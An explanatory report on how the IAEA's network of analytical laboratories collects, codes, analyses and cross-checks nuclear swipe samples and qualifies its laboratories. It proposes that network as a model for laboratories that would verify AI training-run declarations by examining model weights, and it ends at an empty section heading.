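# The IAEA's network of analytical laboratories as a model for laboratories that examine AI models

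## What is the IAEA's laboratory network, and why does the agency need one?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. As part of that work, inspectors collect dust by wiping squares of cotton cloth over surfaces in nuclear plants. Laboratories then search the cloths for traces of uranium and plutonium that do not fit what the state has reported. The agency's own laboratories can handle only a minority of the cloths, so it sends the rest to member states' laboratories that it has tested and accepted for the work. Together with the agency's own, these laboratories form the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL).

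Artificial intelligence may one day raise a similar problem. If governments agree that developers must report their largest training runs, someone will have to check whether a given AI model came from an unreported run. Laboratories in several countries could try to do this by examining the model itself, roughly as the NWAL examines dust. The nuclear system has been running for about thirty years, so it is the place to start.

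### Correct declarations and complete ones

The IAEA verifies that states keep their nuclear promises through inspections, measurements and record checks, which it calls "safeguards". Most of those promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, every member that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promises never to acquire one. Each of these states enters into a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares all its nuclear material and sets up a system to track it.

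According to the IAEA director general's yearly report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Of these, 144 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025 and collected nearly 1,000 samples, including both dust and other material.

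The amounts in a state's declaration can be wrong, which the IAEA treats as a question of "correctness". Inspectors can discover such errors by measuring the material and comparing the result with the books. The state can also leave something out, which is a question of "completeness", and then the books have no entry for inspectors to check.

Until 1991 the agency worked almost entirely on checking that states' declarations were correct. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a background paper for the US Congress, says the IAEA assumed that national intelligence services would uncover secret plants. Its inspectors did not normally enter buildings that weren't on their list, even buildings next door to ones they visited regularly. A state that wanted to cheat could therefore hide a secret site beside a legitimate one, and the two could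 share staff, power and guards.

After Iraq showed what such an arrangement could miss, the agency's governing body, the Board of Governors, made a series of decisions between 1991 and 1993 asking the director general to verify that states' declarations were both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). Counting declared material could not show that a declaration was complete, but analyzing dust could help, because of the physics of uranium.

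### What a speck of uranium can reveal

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass because they have different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Uranium-235 is the only one of the three that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment is the industrial process that raises its share. Fuel for the most common type of power reactor needs 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. A nuclear explosion is impossible below 20 percent, and an effective weapon needs far more. Every enrichment plant also leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

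The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which is almost entirely man-made. A reactor produces it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically from the used fuel.

An isotope ratio is the number of atoms of one isotope in a sample divided by the number of another. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 0.007 in natural uranium and about 9 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. Ordinary chemistry hardly changes this ratio, so a laboratory can still tell how enriched the uranium is after a plant has dissolved it, turned it into a gas or pressed it into pellets.

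A plant also cannot stop all of its uranium from escaping. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that even the best filters only reduce releases, and that instruments of the mid-1990s could already identify less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. *Swipe Check*, an IAEA article on the agency's laboratory for environmental samples, gives a detection limit below a trillionth of a gram. In the article, Stephan Vogt, the head of the laboratory, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where some dust remains however often you clean.

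Laboratories examine a swipe in one of two ways. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole sample, add a known amount of a separated isotope as a reference, purify the uranium and plutonium, and measure them in a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. The result is an average over everything on the cloth. In particle analysis, they find individual grains, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure each one separately.

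Suppose a cloth carries 1,000 uranium particles of equal mass, 999 of them natural and one enriched to 90 percent. Bulk analysis gives an average of about 0.79 percent uranium-235, which looks like very slightly enriched uranium. Particle analysis gives 90 percent if the instrument finds the enriched particle.

Finding the grain takes work. David Donohue, then head of the IAEA's clean laboratory, described the procedure in *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002). The instrument makes one image of the uranium-235 in a small area and another of the uranium-238, and a computer compares the two spot by spot. One automated session may cover more than 200 areas and several thousand uranium particles. The uncertainty comes mostly from the rarer isotope, because a tiny grain yields few atoms of it to count. Particle analysis also costs much more than bulk analysis.

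Analysts can also date some particles. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium-241, so americium builds up in a plutonium particle from the day a plant last purified the plutonium. An analyst can estimate that date by measuring the ratio of the two elements. A recent date would be hard to explain if the particle came from a reactor complex that a state claims to have shut down years ago.

Enriched particles prove that somebody enriched uranium, but not that it happened where the inspector found them, because dust travels on wind, clothing and equipment. Donohue also warned evaluators to watch for contamination and mistakes. When a result does not fit a declaration, the IAEA asks the laboratory to check its work, analyses stored samples or sends inspectors back for new ones.

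### From Iraq to routine sampling

The IAEA learned in Iraq how useful dust could be to inspectors. The agreement that ended the 1991 Gulf War gave the United Nations the right to inspect every Iraqi nuclear site, declared or suspected, and the Security Council gave the IAEA the job. Iraq had about a month to prepare. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Iraqis removed much of the most incriminating equipment and made up stories to explain what was left. The missing equipment included calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by bending beams of its atoms with magnets.

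Inspectors at one bombed facility could not take samples in the usual way, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. Analysts found uranium of every grade on the towels, from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA traces its swipe samples back to this improvisation.

According to the IAEA Bulletin, some samples from Iraq contained extremely depleted uranium of a kind that only electromagnetic separation could have produced, and nobody knew of a country that still used the method. Other samples showed that Iraq had irradiated uranium and made very small quantities of plutonium without reporting it. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose its enrichment programme. Earlier inspections had missed the programme, although some of its prototype plants were on the same sites as civilian facilities under safeguards.

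Because Iraq had lost a war, inspectors had far more access there than they have under ordinary safeguards agreements. But the method also proved useful elsewhere. In South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, the IAEA used similar techniques to gain extra assurance that the state had accounted for all the material from its weapons programme. In North Korea, the analyses, together with other information, led the agency to conclude that the country's initial report was incomplete, because the plutonium it listed did not match the reprocessing the country had actually carried out.

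The IAEA took about five years to turn environmental sampling from an improvisation into a routine. Donohue and Zeisler (1992), two IAEA scientists who wrote about the Iraqi samples soon after the first inspections, reported that some had required new or adapted analytical methods. In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, centred on environmental monitoring, and ran field trials at enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and research complexes. The Board endorsed the programme's general direction in March 1995. Environmental sampling became a regular inspection measure in 1996.

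Environmental samples can be soil, water or vegetation, but the IAEA chose to rely mainly on swipes, which are cloths ten centimetres square that inspectors wipe over surfaces. Inspectors can take swipes inside buildings, whereas soil and water usually come from some distance away, where traces are sparse. A swipe is also easier to carry than a kilogram of soil, and an inspector can take several from the same spot.

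Environmental sampling is most useful for detecting secret work at known sites, because swipes work best in places that inspectors can already enter. The Office of Technology Assessment expected sampling in and around declared sites to cost the agency little, but expected monitoring the air over wide areas for unknown plants to be very expensive.

### Which laboratories belong

The IAEA itself runs the network's central laboratory, the Safeguards Analytical Laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The laboratory has two parts. The Nuclear Material Laboratory measures samples of the material that a state has declared, and the IAEA uses the results to check the state's accounts. The Environmental Sample Laboratory looks for signs of material or activities that the state has not declared.

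According to the IAEA's 2025 report, the network has 26 qualified laboratories in addition to Seibersdorf. They are in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Commission also takes part. The members include all five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers and several states without nuclear weapons.

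These 26 laboratories do not all do the same work, and many of them do not analyse dust. The Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States, a member since 2016, lists the five areas in which a laboratory can qualify in SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories*:

- analysis of environmental samples;
- analysis of nuclear material;
- characterisation of materials;
- analysis of heavy water, which some reactors use in place of ordinary water;
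- reference materials, quality control and other support.

Savannah River qualified in the second and the last of these. Among other things, it makes tiny particles with a precisely known content of uranium and plutonium, which other laboratories use to test their instruments. The IAEA has approved only three programmes to make such particles. The United States has seven of the network's laboratories, more than a quarter of the total. Six are under its Department of Energy and one is in the armed forces.

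Published counts of the network often mix the whole with the part that handles environmental samples. Wagman's infographic *Life cycle of a sample* (October 2022) gives the clearest figure for that part, 16 qualified laboratories in addition to Seibersdorf, so a count of 26 laboratories for environmental samples is probably about ten too high. Older figures are harder to interpret. The online version of *Swipe Check* gives 18 laboratories in eight member states and the European Atomic Energy Community, but then names nine states. The print version, in the IAEA Bulletin (2016), gives 19. These figures don't establish a decline, because the agency may have counted differently each time.

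The whole network has grown slowly. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, counted 25 laboratories in twelve member states and the European Commission. The 2025 report lists one more laboratory and one more state.

### Why one laboratory is not enough

The IAEA uses a network of laboratories, although doing everything at Seibersdorf would be simpler. The samples would then stay in the agency's custody, and no government laboratory would help judge other governments. In the IAEA Bulletin, Donohue gave three reasons for having the network.

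Some methods cost more than the agency can afford. Donohue's examples were fission-track analysis and accelerator mass spectrometry. In fission-track analysis, a laboratory puts particles against a plastic film and exposes them to neutrons in a reactor. Grains that contain uranium-235 leave tracks in the film, which show the analyst where to look. Accelerator mass spectrometry uses a particle accelerator to count isotopes too rare for an ordinary mass spectrometer. A state with a large nuclear research programme may already have this equipment, and it would make little sense for the IAEA to build its own to analyse a few hundred swipes a year.

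Donohue's second reason was spare capacity, for times when more samples arrive than Seibersdorf can process. By 2024, Balsley and colleagues reported, Seibersdorf still analysed nearly all the nuclear material samples but had room for no more than 20 percent of the environmental ones. The number of environmental samples had doubled within a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year. At that rate, the laboratories Donohue described as a reserve have to analyse at least 480 environmental samples a year, and the network as a whole is short of capacity.

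The last reason is that a network can give the agency more confidence in a result. An inspector takes several swipes from one spot, and the IAEA can send them to different laboratories under code numbers that hide their origin. If one laboratory reports highly enriched uranium, the cause may be a dirty bench or a badly set instrument. Those explanations become much less likely if a second laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, finds the same thing on another swipe. The second measurement is most useful when the two laboratories share few possible sources of error. This kind of cross-checking also looks like the most attractive part of the system for anyone who wants to check AI models, but applying it to them requires some idea of what to measure.

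### AI models and declared training

The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks. Each consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions. The program is often similar across models. The information a model contains and the way it behaves depend mainly on its weights.

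Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training sets them, usually from a random start. The program guesses the next fragment of a text and compares its guess with the real one. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would have made the error larger or smaller, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

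A large model goes through this cycle a great many times.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities by learning from a very large amount of text and other data. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, typically on far less data, to make it follow instructions or specialise in a subject, and usually changes the weights only a little. Developers also have models practise on tasks and reinforce what succeeds, and this later training can also use a lot of computing.

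The weights are stored in a computer file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone, including a laboratory that wants to examine the model, can download it, run it and fine-tune it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own machines and lets customers send questions and receive answers. To examine a closed model, a laboratory would need someone to give it access to the file, which may be the developer's most valuable secret.

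An agreement on AI might well start from training runs, because they are the expensive step. The largest ones occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so few organisations can carry them out, and models from larger runs tend to be more capable. The size of a run can also be estimated. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 500 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion fragments would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission if training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

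A duty between states to declare training runs could warn other governments of a new and possibly dangerous capability, trigger safety tests before anyone uses the model, or make it possible to check a limit on the size of runs. But the amount of computing is a cruder measure than enrichment. Physics fixes the enrichment level below which uranium cannot explode, while better training methods keep lowering the amount of computing that a given ability requires.

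Declared training runs would raise the same two questions as declared uranium. A developer might understate the size of a run it reports, or it might not report a run at all, which would be undeclared training. If the resulting model were discovered, the developer could claim that it was only a fine-tuned version of a model it had already declared, or of an open-weight model that anyone can download. Weight analysis, which infers a model's origin or training from its weights, would be a way to test that claim.

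## How does a sample travel from an inspected site to a coded result?

Inspectors collect dust from the site on a swipe, staff at Seibersdorf relabel and screen the swipe, one or more laboratories analyse it, and evaluators at the IAEA compare the findings with what the state has declared. The inspectors and evaluators have to know where the dust came from, but the analysts are not supposed to know.

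### Collecting the dust

The cloth starts in the clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, where staff assemble the sampling kits. A speck of uranium on an unused cloth could later look like evidence against a state, so they work in filtered air and check that the cloths carry no radioactive traces. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) puts their output at about 1,000 kits a year. A kit holds cotton cloths in separate bags, clean-room gloves, spare bags, labels, a form, a pen and a roll of aluminium foil, which gives the inspector a clean work surface. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski's review of the programme's first five years, *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, gives the normal number of cloths as seven. Each kit already has an identification number when the inspectors pick it up.

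Inspectors take swipes in teams of at least two. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), one person handles the cloth and an assistant avoids touching it. Before the team enters the site, the assistant swipes the team's hands and clothing. If a laboratory later finds enriched uranium on the swipes from the site, evaluators can check this first swipe to see whether the team might have brought it in.

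The procedure is different in a hot cell, a shielded chamber where workers use remote manipulators to handle highly radioactive material. An inspector can't reach in, so the plant's operator takes and packs the sample under the inspector's direction. The inspected party therefore handles the evidence, which the rest of the procedure avoids.

The inspectors follow a plan for the facility and, at least on early visits, wipe the surfaces most likely to hold traces of past work. A set of cloths wiped over neighbouring patches at one location counts as one "point sample", and a set wiped over patches at several locations counts as one "composite sample". Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2001 that inspectors had moved mainly to composite samples, which reduced the number of samples to analyse without, in their view, reducing sensitivity. But an analyst who finds an enriched grain in a composite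 sample can't say as precisely which bench or pipe it came from.

Inspectors put each cloth in its own bag, then put the bags together in a larger one. Donohue explained in the IAEA Bulletin that inspectors keep both the unused kits and the finished samples under their own control to prevent contamination and tampering. Most swipes contain so little radioactive material that the transport rules allow an inspector to take them to Austria by hand. Others travel by secure shipment. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, describes the system in 1997, when all samples went to Seibersdorf under seal so that it would show if anyone had opened the package on the way.

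### A new number and a first look

When a sample arrives, the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, which also runs the inspections, gives it a new number. People at the site could have seen the kit's original number while inspectors were using the kit and its paperwork, so the new number breaks the link between the sample and the site. Cooley and colleagues do not say outright who holds the key to the code, but it must be the department, since it assigns the numbers and later matches the results to the right facility.

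Staff at Seibersdorf then screen every swipe without taking it out of its bag. They first measure its gamma rays for an hour, which reveals radioactive substances such as the caesium and cobalt that reactors produce. Unless the swipe is too radioactive for the clean laboratory, a robot arm holds it in front of an X-ray tube for four or five hours. The tube's X-rays cause any uranium on the cloth to emit X-rays too, which a detector picks up.

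Screening is far less sensitive than the analysis that follows. The X-ray system can detect uranium down to about 35 billionths of a gram per square centimetre. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about four trillionths of a gram, so more than 8,000 of them could sit on a square centimetre undetected. A blank result at this stage is therefore almost no evidence of whether the state is hiding something. Staff mainly use the results to decide how to ship the swipe safely and which methods to try on it.

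The choice of methods also depends on the purpose of the inspection. The agency may have a swipe from a hot cell tested for plutonium, and one from an enrichment plant tested for uranium enriched above the declared level. It then picks laboratories qualified for the work. Kuhn and Fischer, in *Environmental Sampling Information*, describe a database that produces the instruction letters for the analyses and tracks their progress.

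### What the laboratory knows

The laboratory receives the material, a code number and a request for particular measurements, but not the name of the country or the facility. According to the IAEA (2012), the agency's own scientists also analyse samples without knowing which country they came from.

The most obvious reason to hide a sample's origin from the laboratory is to prevent favouritism. An analyst in a government laboratory might be lenient with a sample from home or from an ally, or stricter with one from a rival. A government might also press its laboratory over a particular inspection, but it would first have to find out which numbered bags came from that inspection.

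Coding also protects against unintentional bias. Suppose an analyst knows that a swipe comes from a plant that declares fuel enriched to 4 percent, and the instrument measures a single grain at 60 percent. The analyst might suspect the instrument and drop the reading. Another analyst, who knew that the same swipe came from a state under suspicion, might be too quick to believe it. If they didn't know which plant the swipe came from, neither would have much reason to expect a particular result.

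The code can't hide what is on the cloth, though. The extremely depleted uranium from Iraq, for instance, identified only the process used, but an analyst who had followed news of the 1991 inspections could have guessed the country. A laboratory in a state with its own enrichment plants may also recognise their uranium on a coded swipe. The cloth itself can show that a sample came from a hot cell, because inspectors use small cellulose wipes there and cotton in most other places.

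So coding probably works best for ordinary samples, such as natural uranium or common reactor fuel, which could have come from any of dozens of plants, and worst for unusual ones, over which a government would have the most reason to interfere. The IAEA notes in *Swipe Check* that it mixes blind control samples in with the real ones, which partly remedies this problem.

### Burning the cloth, or searching it

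For bulk analysis, chemists burn the cloth in a furnace at 600°C for four hours and dissolve the ash in acid. They put part of the liquid in an archive and divide the rest into two portions. To one they add a known quantity of uranium-233, an isotope that is normally absent from the sample. If they add a billion atoms of it and the mass spectrometer counts five atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-233, the portion held five billion atoms of uranium-238:

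atoms of uranium-238 = atoms of uranium-233 added × measured ratio of 238 to 233

Purification removes some uranium, but it removes both isotopes in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The other portion, which has no added isotope, gives the sample's own isotope ratios. The IAEA puts the accuracy at 5 to 10 percent for the amount of material and 1 to 5 percent for the ratios.

For particle analysis, the laboratory first removes grains from the cloth, either by shaking them loose with ultrasound in a liquid or by pressing a sticky carbon disc against the cloth to lift some of them off. In one common method, a mass spectrometer then fires oxygen ions at the grains and sorts the atoms that fly off. *The Benefits of LG-SIMS Automated Particle Measurement (APM) Screening Data* (Dabbs, Baude and colleagues, 2024) describes two passes with this instrument. A fast automatic scan finds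 the uranium particles and roughly estimates their enrichment, and the operator then chooses some of them for slower, more accurate measurement. The scan can give the IAEA an early warning that a plant has exceeded its declared enrichment, but the agency makes formal findings only after it has the second set of results.

Even the accurate measurement has a margin of error, which can be estimated from the number of atoms counted. The spectrometer registers about one in a thousand of the atoms in a grain. For a natural uranium particle with ten billion atoms, that is roughly 10 million counts of uranium-238 and just under 100,000 of uranium-235, and practical losses can cut both by a factor of ten. Random counts vary by about their square root, so a count of 10,000 has an uncertainty of 100, or 1 percent. The IAEA gives a range of 1 to 5 percent for a clean particle of this size, and the uncertainty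 is larger for smaller or dirtier grains. Two laboratories could therefore report 0.70 and 0.73 percent uranium-235 for identical grains even if both did good work.

### Replicates, portions and extracts

There are three easily confused ways to get more than one measurement from a sample. Replicate swipes are separate cloths that an inspector has wiped over the same spot or right next to it. A divided swipe is one cloth, or the liquid made from it, split into portions. An extract is a set of particles that an analyst has lifted from one cloth, leaving others behind.

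The IAEA uses all three, but at different points. Inspectors routinely take replicates. Chemists divide a sample inside a laboratory, after dissolving the cloth, and extraction also takes place in a laboratory. The evidence suggests that different laboratories receive replicate swipes, not pieces of one cloth. The agency does not mention cutting up a swipe for two laboratories in the main descriptions of its procedure, whereas inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty do split individual samples.

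The agency's use of "subsample" is confusing. Its 2011 handbook says that "subsamples" go to the network laboratories, and the word must mean whole cloths rather than pieces of one, because the handbook also says that staff can X-ray a subsample inside its plastic bag. Donohue must mean whole cloths too, since he wrote of taking several replicate subsamples at each location. Elsewhere, the handbook uses "subsampled" for lifting particles off a swipe with a sticky disc.

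The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* (2021) says that every sample gets particle analysis, and that a separate laboratory often does bulk analysis in parallel. Many samples therefore go to two laboratories, but neither repeats the other's measurement.

The IAEA does not appear to publish how often two laboratories run the same analysis on replicates from the same spot. Donohue listed such parallel measurements among the purposes of the network, so they must happen at least sometimes. Balsley and colleagues found the network short of capacity, so the agency is unlikely to do this for every sample, and some published findings may not have a second, matching measurement behind them.

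### How two careful laboratories can disagree

When two laboratories do run the same analysis, they can get different answers without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a surface holds a handful of highly enriched particles among thousands of natural ones, and the dust ends up in two equal halves, one for each laboratory. Each enriched particle has a one in two chance of landing in the first half. The chance that all n of them land there is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that they all land in the second half is the same. The probability that one laboratory gets every enriched particle and the other gets none is therefore

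2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

For five particles this comes to 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. Both laboratories would then report accurately, but one would report highly enriched uranium and the other would report nothing unusual.

An even split is optimistic, because one cloth may have passed over a dustier patch or an inspector may have pressed harder on it. If one cloth picks up 80 percent of the dust and the other 20 percent, the chance that one of them has no enriched particles is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ.

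| Enriched particles in total | One half has none, even split | One half has none, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 68% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 1% |

The odds are even worse with more cloths. Suppose the five particles fall at random on six replicate swipes, and the IAEA sends two of the six to different laboratories. The chance that each laboratory receives at least one enriched particle is about 33 percent. In 13 percent of cases neither receives one. In the remaining 54 percent exactly one does, so the two laboratories would contradict each other even if they detected every particle.

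Real laboratories miss some particles because they extract only part of the dust and measure only some of what they extract. Particles may also stick together, so that five grains behave like two or three. Both effects make disagreement more likely.

Dissolving the sample avoids this problem. Five enriched particles contain about 50 billion atoms of uranium. After they are dissolved and stirred, each half of the liquid holds 25 billion atoms, give or take roughly 100,000, so two laboratories would get nearly the same result. But they would measure only the average and lose the detail that the particle analysts were looking for.

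So if a second laboratory finds no enriched particles, that does not refute a find by the first. How much the second result counts depends on how many particles the first laboratory found. If it found two, the second could easily have found none by chance. If it found 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, even if the particles were spread rather unevenly between the cloths, and the IAEA has reason to suspect contamination or a faulty measurement.

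### Back to the declaration

The laboratories send their results to the Department of Safeguards, which stores them in a secure database. Kuhn and colleagues write that analysts there can search it by country, type of facility or laboratory. The evaluators have to match the results to the places the samples came from, so they know which state they are judging, and coding does nothing to prevent bias on their part.

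Other organizations may also handle the results on the way. *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* (2008), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, says that results went to the American part of the network for entry into its own database, and that the IAEA reviewed the data. If the entries carry only code numbers, users of the American database can't see directly which country each result concerns.

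The evaluators compare the results with the declaration and with the site's baseline, a profile of the traces its known activities leave. By June 1997, inspectors had taken baseline swipes at some 700 points in more than 45 enrichment plants and hot cell complexes, according to Cooley and colleagues. The evaluators add later results to the profile, which makes a new kind of particle easier to spot. But if they accept a wrong explanation for an odd grain in the baseline, similar grains will look normal from then on.

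For a baseline, the evaluators write a report on the facility, discuss it with the state, and may revise it if the state supplies relevant new information. Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues (2023) say in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* that the growing number of samples and the variety of data have become a challenge for analysts.

### When results conflict

The three responses that Donohue described for results that do not fit a declaration suit a disagreement between two laboratories just as well.

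The easiest way to check a result is to ask the laboratory that reported it to look again. The laboratory can look for a copying error, a badly set instrument or a molecule with nearly the same mass as the isotope being measured. It may also measure some of the material again. But if a grain got onto the cloth from a dirty bench, the laboratory will find that grain again and wrongly confirm the result.

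The IAEA can also turn to its archive. Seibersdorf keeps samples in reserve, and for bulk analysis the chemists also set aside some of the liquid. This liquid comes from the same burned cloth as the first result, so it contains any contamination that got in before it was set aside. A replicate swipe that never left its bag has not been through the first laboratory, so a second laboratory can analyse it from the beginning. But because it is a different cloth, it may by chance have picked up none of the particles, so the first result may still be right even if the replicate is blank.

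Neither of these can rule out that the dust got onto the cloths before they reached Seibersdorf, for example from an inspector's sleeve. The swipe that the team took from its own hands and clothing may help show whether this happened. If it doesn't, inspectors have to go back for new samples, which is slower and gives the operator time to clean. A second visit can confirm the first finding, but failing to find the dust on a surface that someone has scrubbed in the meantime does not disprove it.

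Cooley and colleagues add that the agency asks the operator for more information and reviews its other safeguards findings at the site. A plant may have a harmless explanation, such as second-hand equipment that arrived with dust from another country, and shipping records can support or undermine that explanation. None of the published descriptions gives a rule for choosing between two laboratories, such as a majority vote or automatic preference for Seibersdorf. The agency's State Evaluation Groups, which are teams of inspectors, analysts and other specialists, make the decision. Wagman describes how they weigh the swipe results together with everything else the IAEA knows about the state.

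## How does a laboratory qualify, and how are its results checked?

When two laboratories disagree about a swipe, the IAEA's evaluators have to decide how far to trust each one. They can look at what each laboratory demonstrated before it joined the network, and at how it has since performed on samples with known contents.

### Joining the network

The IAEA looks for new laboratories through governments. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), 23 states and the European Commission have support programmes, which give the Department of Safeguards money, experts, equipment and research on top of its regular budget. Balsley and colleagues write that the agency asks these programmes to identify laboratories that already have suitable facilities, skills and experience. All 13 countries with a laboratory in the network have a programme. The other ten states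 with programmes, including Argentina, Finland and Sweden, are an obvious place to look for new laboratories because they have none in the network.

A candidate then has to show that it can make the measurements the IAEA needs. For uranium particles, *NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011), a report on a comparison exercise, gives two requirements for network laboratories that the organisers had agreed with the agency. A laboratory should report the true ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 with an uncertainty of no more than 1 percent, at about 95 percent confidence. It should also measure two rarer isotopes, uranium-234 and uranium-236, when they make up more than one in a million of the atoms. Below that level, it need only report an upper limit. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so its presence can show that somebody has recycled uranium from used fuel. A candidate for particle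 analysis presumably has to meet the same standard as members.

Balsley and colleagues put the usual time to qualify at two to five years. They don't break it down, but the comparison exercises show how slowly test samples move. The 2011 exercise involved only two small discs per laboratory, yet it took from March to the end of September, and the organisers extended the deadline by almost ten weeks for everyone. Laboratories that used fission-track analysis got another two weeks because they had trouble getting time in a nuclear reactor. *NUSIMEP-8* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) describes a later exercise that ran from April 2012 to October 2013 after difficulties with nuclear transport. A candidate that does badly on one set of samples has to find the fault, correct it and wait for the next set, and two or three rounds of this can take several years. The IAEA now needs a month longer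 than in 2019 to process an average environmental sample, mainly because the existing members can't work any faster.

A laboratory qualifies for a type of analysis, and sometimes for only one method. SRNL's *Savannah River National Laboratory Qualified Under Network of Analytical Laboratories* (2023) gives a typical history. The laboratory qualified in 2016 to measure plutonium with one kind of mass spectrometer. In 2022 it added a chemical method for uranium and a method that measures both elements against a known amount of an added isotope, as bulk analysis does. In 2023 it qualified to make reference particles. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had analysed environmental samples for the IAEA since 1998 but needed a separate qualification before it could make particles.

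Some laboratories also hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, not the IAEA, grants it after examining the laboratory, and lists the methods it has found acceptable. SRNL, for example, has accredited methods for measuring how much uranium or plutonium a sample contains. Slides from a workshop at a physics institute in Trieste (ICTP–IAEA, 2022) list the standard's main requirements, including impartiality, confidentiality, suitable staff and equipment, validated methods, properly calculated uncertainties, full records and internal audits.

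Accreditation helps most when something has gone wrong. If an evaluator doubts a result, an accredited laboratory should be able to show who handled the sample, which instrument they used and when they last calibrated it. But good records don't prove that the laboratory can do a difficult analysis. In the 2011 exercise, only nine of the 17 participants described themselves as certified, accredited or authorised for this kind of measurement.

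### Blanks and spikes

A laboratory that knows it is being tested may take more care than usual. In the 2011 exercise, where all 17 participants knew, only 11 said they had followed their routine procedure for such samples. Blind control samples avoid this problem because the laboratory can't tell them from real ones.

Control samples come in two kinds, blanks and spiked samples. A blank contains nothing that the laboratory should report, so it tests for false positives. If the laboratory finds enriched uranium on a blank, then probably either its own benches or instruments contaminated the sample, or somebody mixed up two samples. In a real inspection, the same mistake could put a state under suspicion for something it hadn't done. A spiked sample contains material that the IAEA added on purpose, so it tests for false negatives. A laboratory that misses the spike might also miss evidence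 of a secret enrichment plant.

The 2011 exercise was not blind, but it seems to have produced a false positive. One participant reported that both of its discs carried "alien" particles, which matched neither of the two materials the organisers had used. The organisers found only those two materials on other discs from the same batches, and concluded that the contamination had happened in the participant's laboratory. The evidence is strong but indirect, because the other discs had not been sent to that laboratory.

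A convincing blank can be harder to make than a clean cloth. A typical swipe carries two or three billionths of a gram of natural uranium, according to Venchiarutti, Stadelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Determination of picogram amounts of uranium in micrometre-sized particles*. A clean cloth might pass for the swipe that inspectors take from their own hands before they enter a site, but it would look odd as a sample from a fuel factory. To imitate a factory sample, the IAEA would need a cloth with ordinary dust and a little natural uranium on it, and nothing enriched.

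It also takes many blanks to show that a laboratory rarely makes mistakes. If a laboratory wrongly reports enriched uranium on a fraction p of blanks, the chance that it gets n blanks in a row right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A laboratory with a high error rate is unlikely to get a long run of blanks right. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of n clean blanks in a row is about 3/n. By that standard, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent after 20 clean blanks and 5 percent after 60. The IAEA would need about 300 to bring that limit down to 1 percent.

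The IAEA does not appear to publish how many blind controls it sends, but the size of the network limits the number. If the 16 outside laboratories that handle environmental samples shared about 480 of them equally, each would get 30 a year, or 60 if every sample had both bulk and particle analysis. With one blank for every ten real samples, a laboratory would get three to six blanks a year and take 10 to 20 years to analyze 60 blanks. By combining results from all 16 laboratories, the agency could get a good estimate of their average error rate within about a year, but the average could mask one careless laboratory. Blind blanks can therefore expose a serious contamination problem at a laboratory, but they are a poor way to measure a small error rate.

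Spiked samples raise a different problem, because even a good laboratory examines only some of the grains on a cloth. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of finding each enriched particle. If the spike has five particles, the laboratory will miss all of them 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). With 20 particles, the chance of missing them all falls to less than 0.1 percent. The IAEA can judge whether a miss counts as a failure only if it knows roughly how many particles it put on the cloth and what they were made of.

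### Making a particle with a known composition

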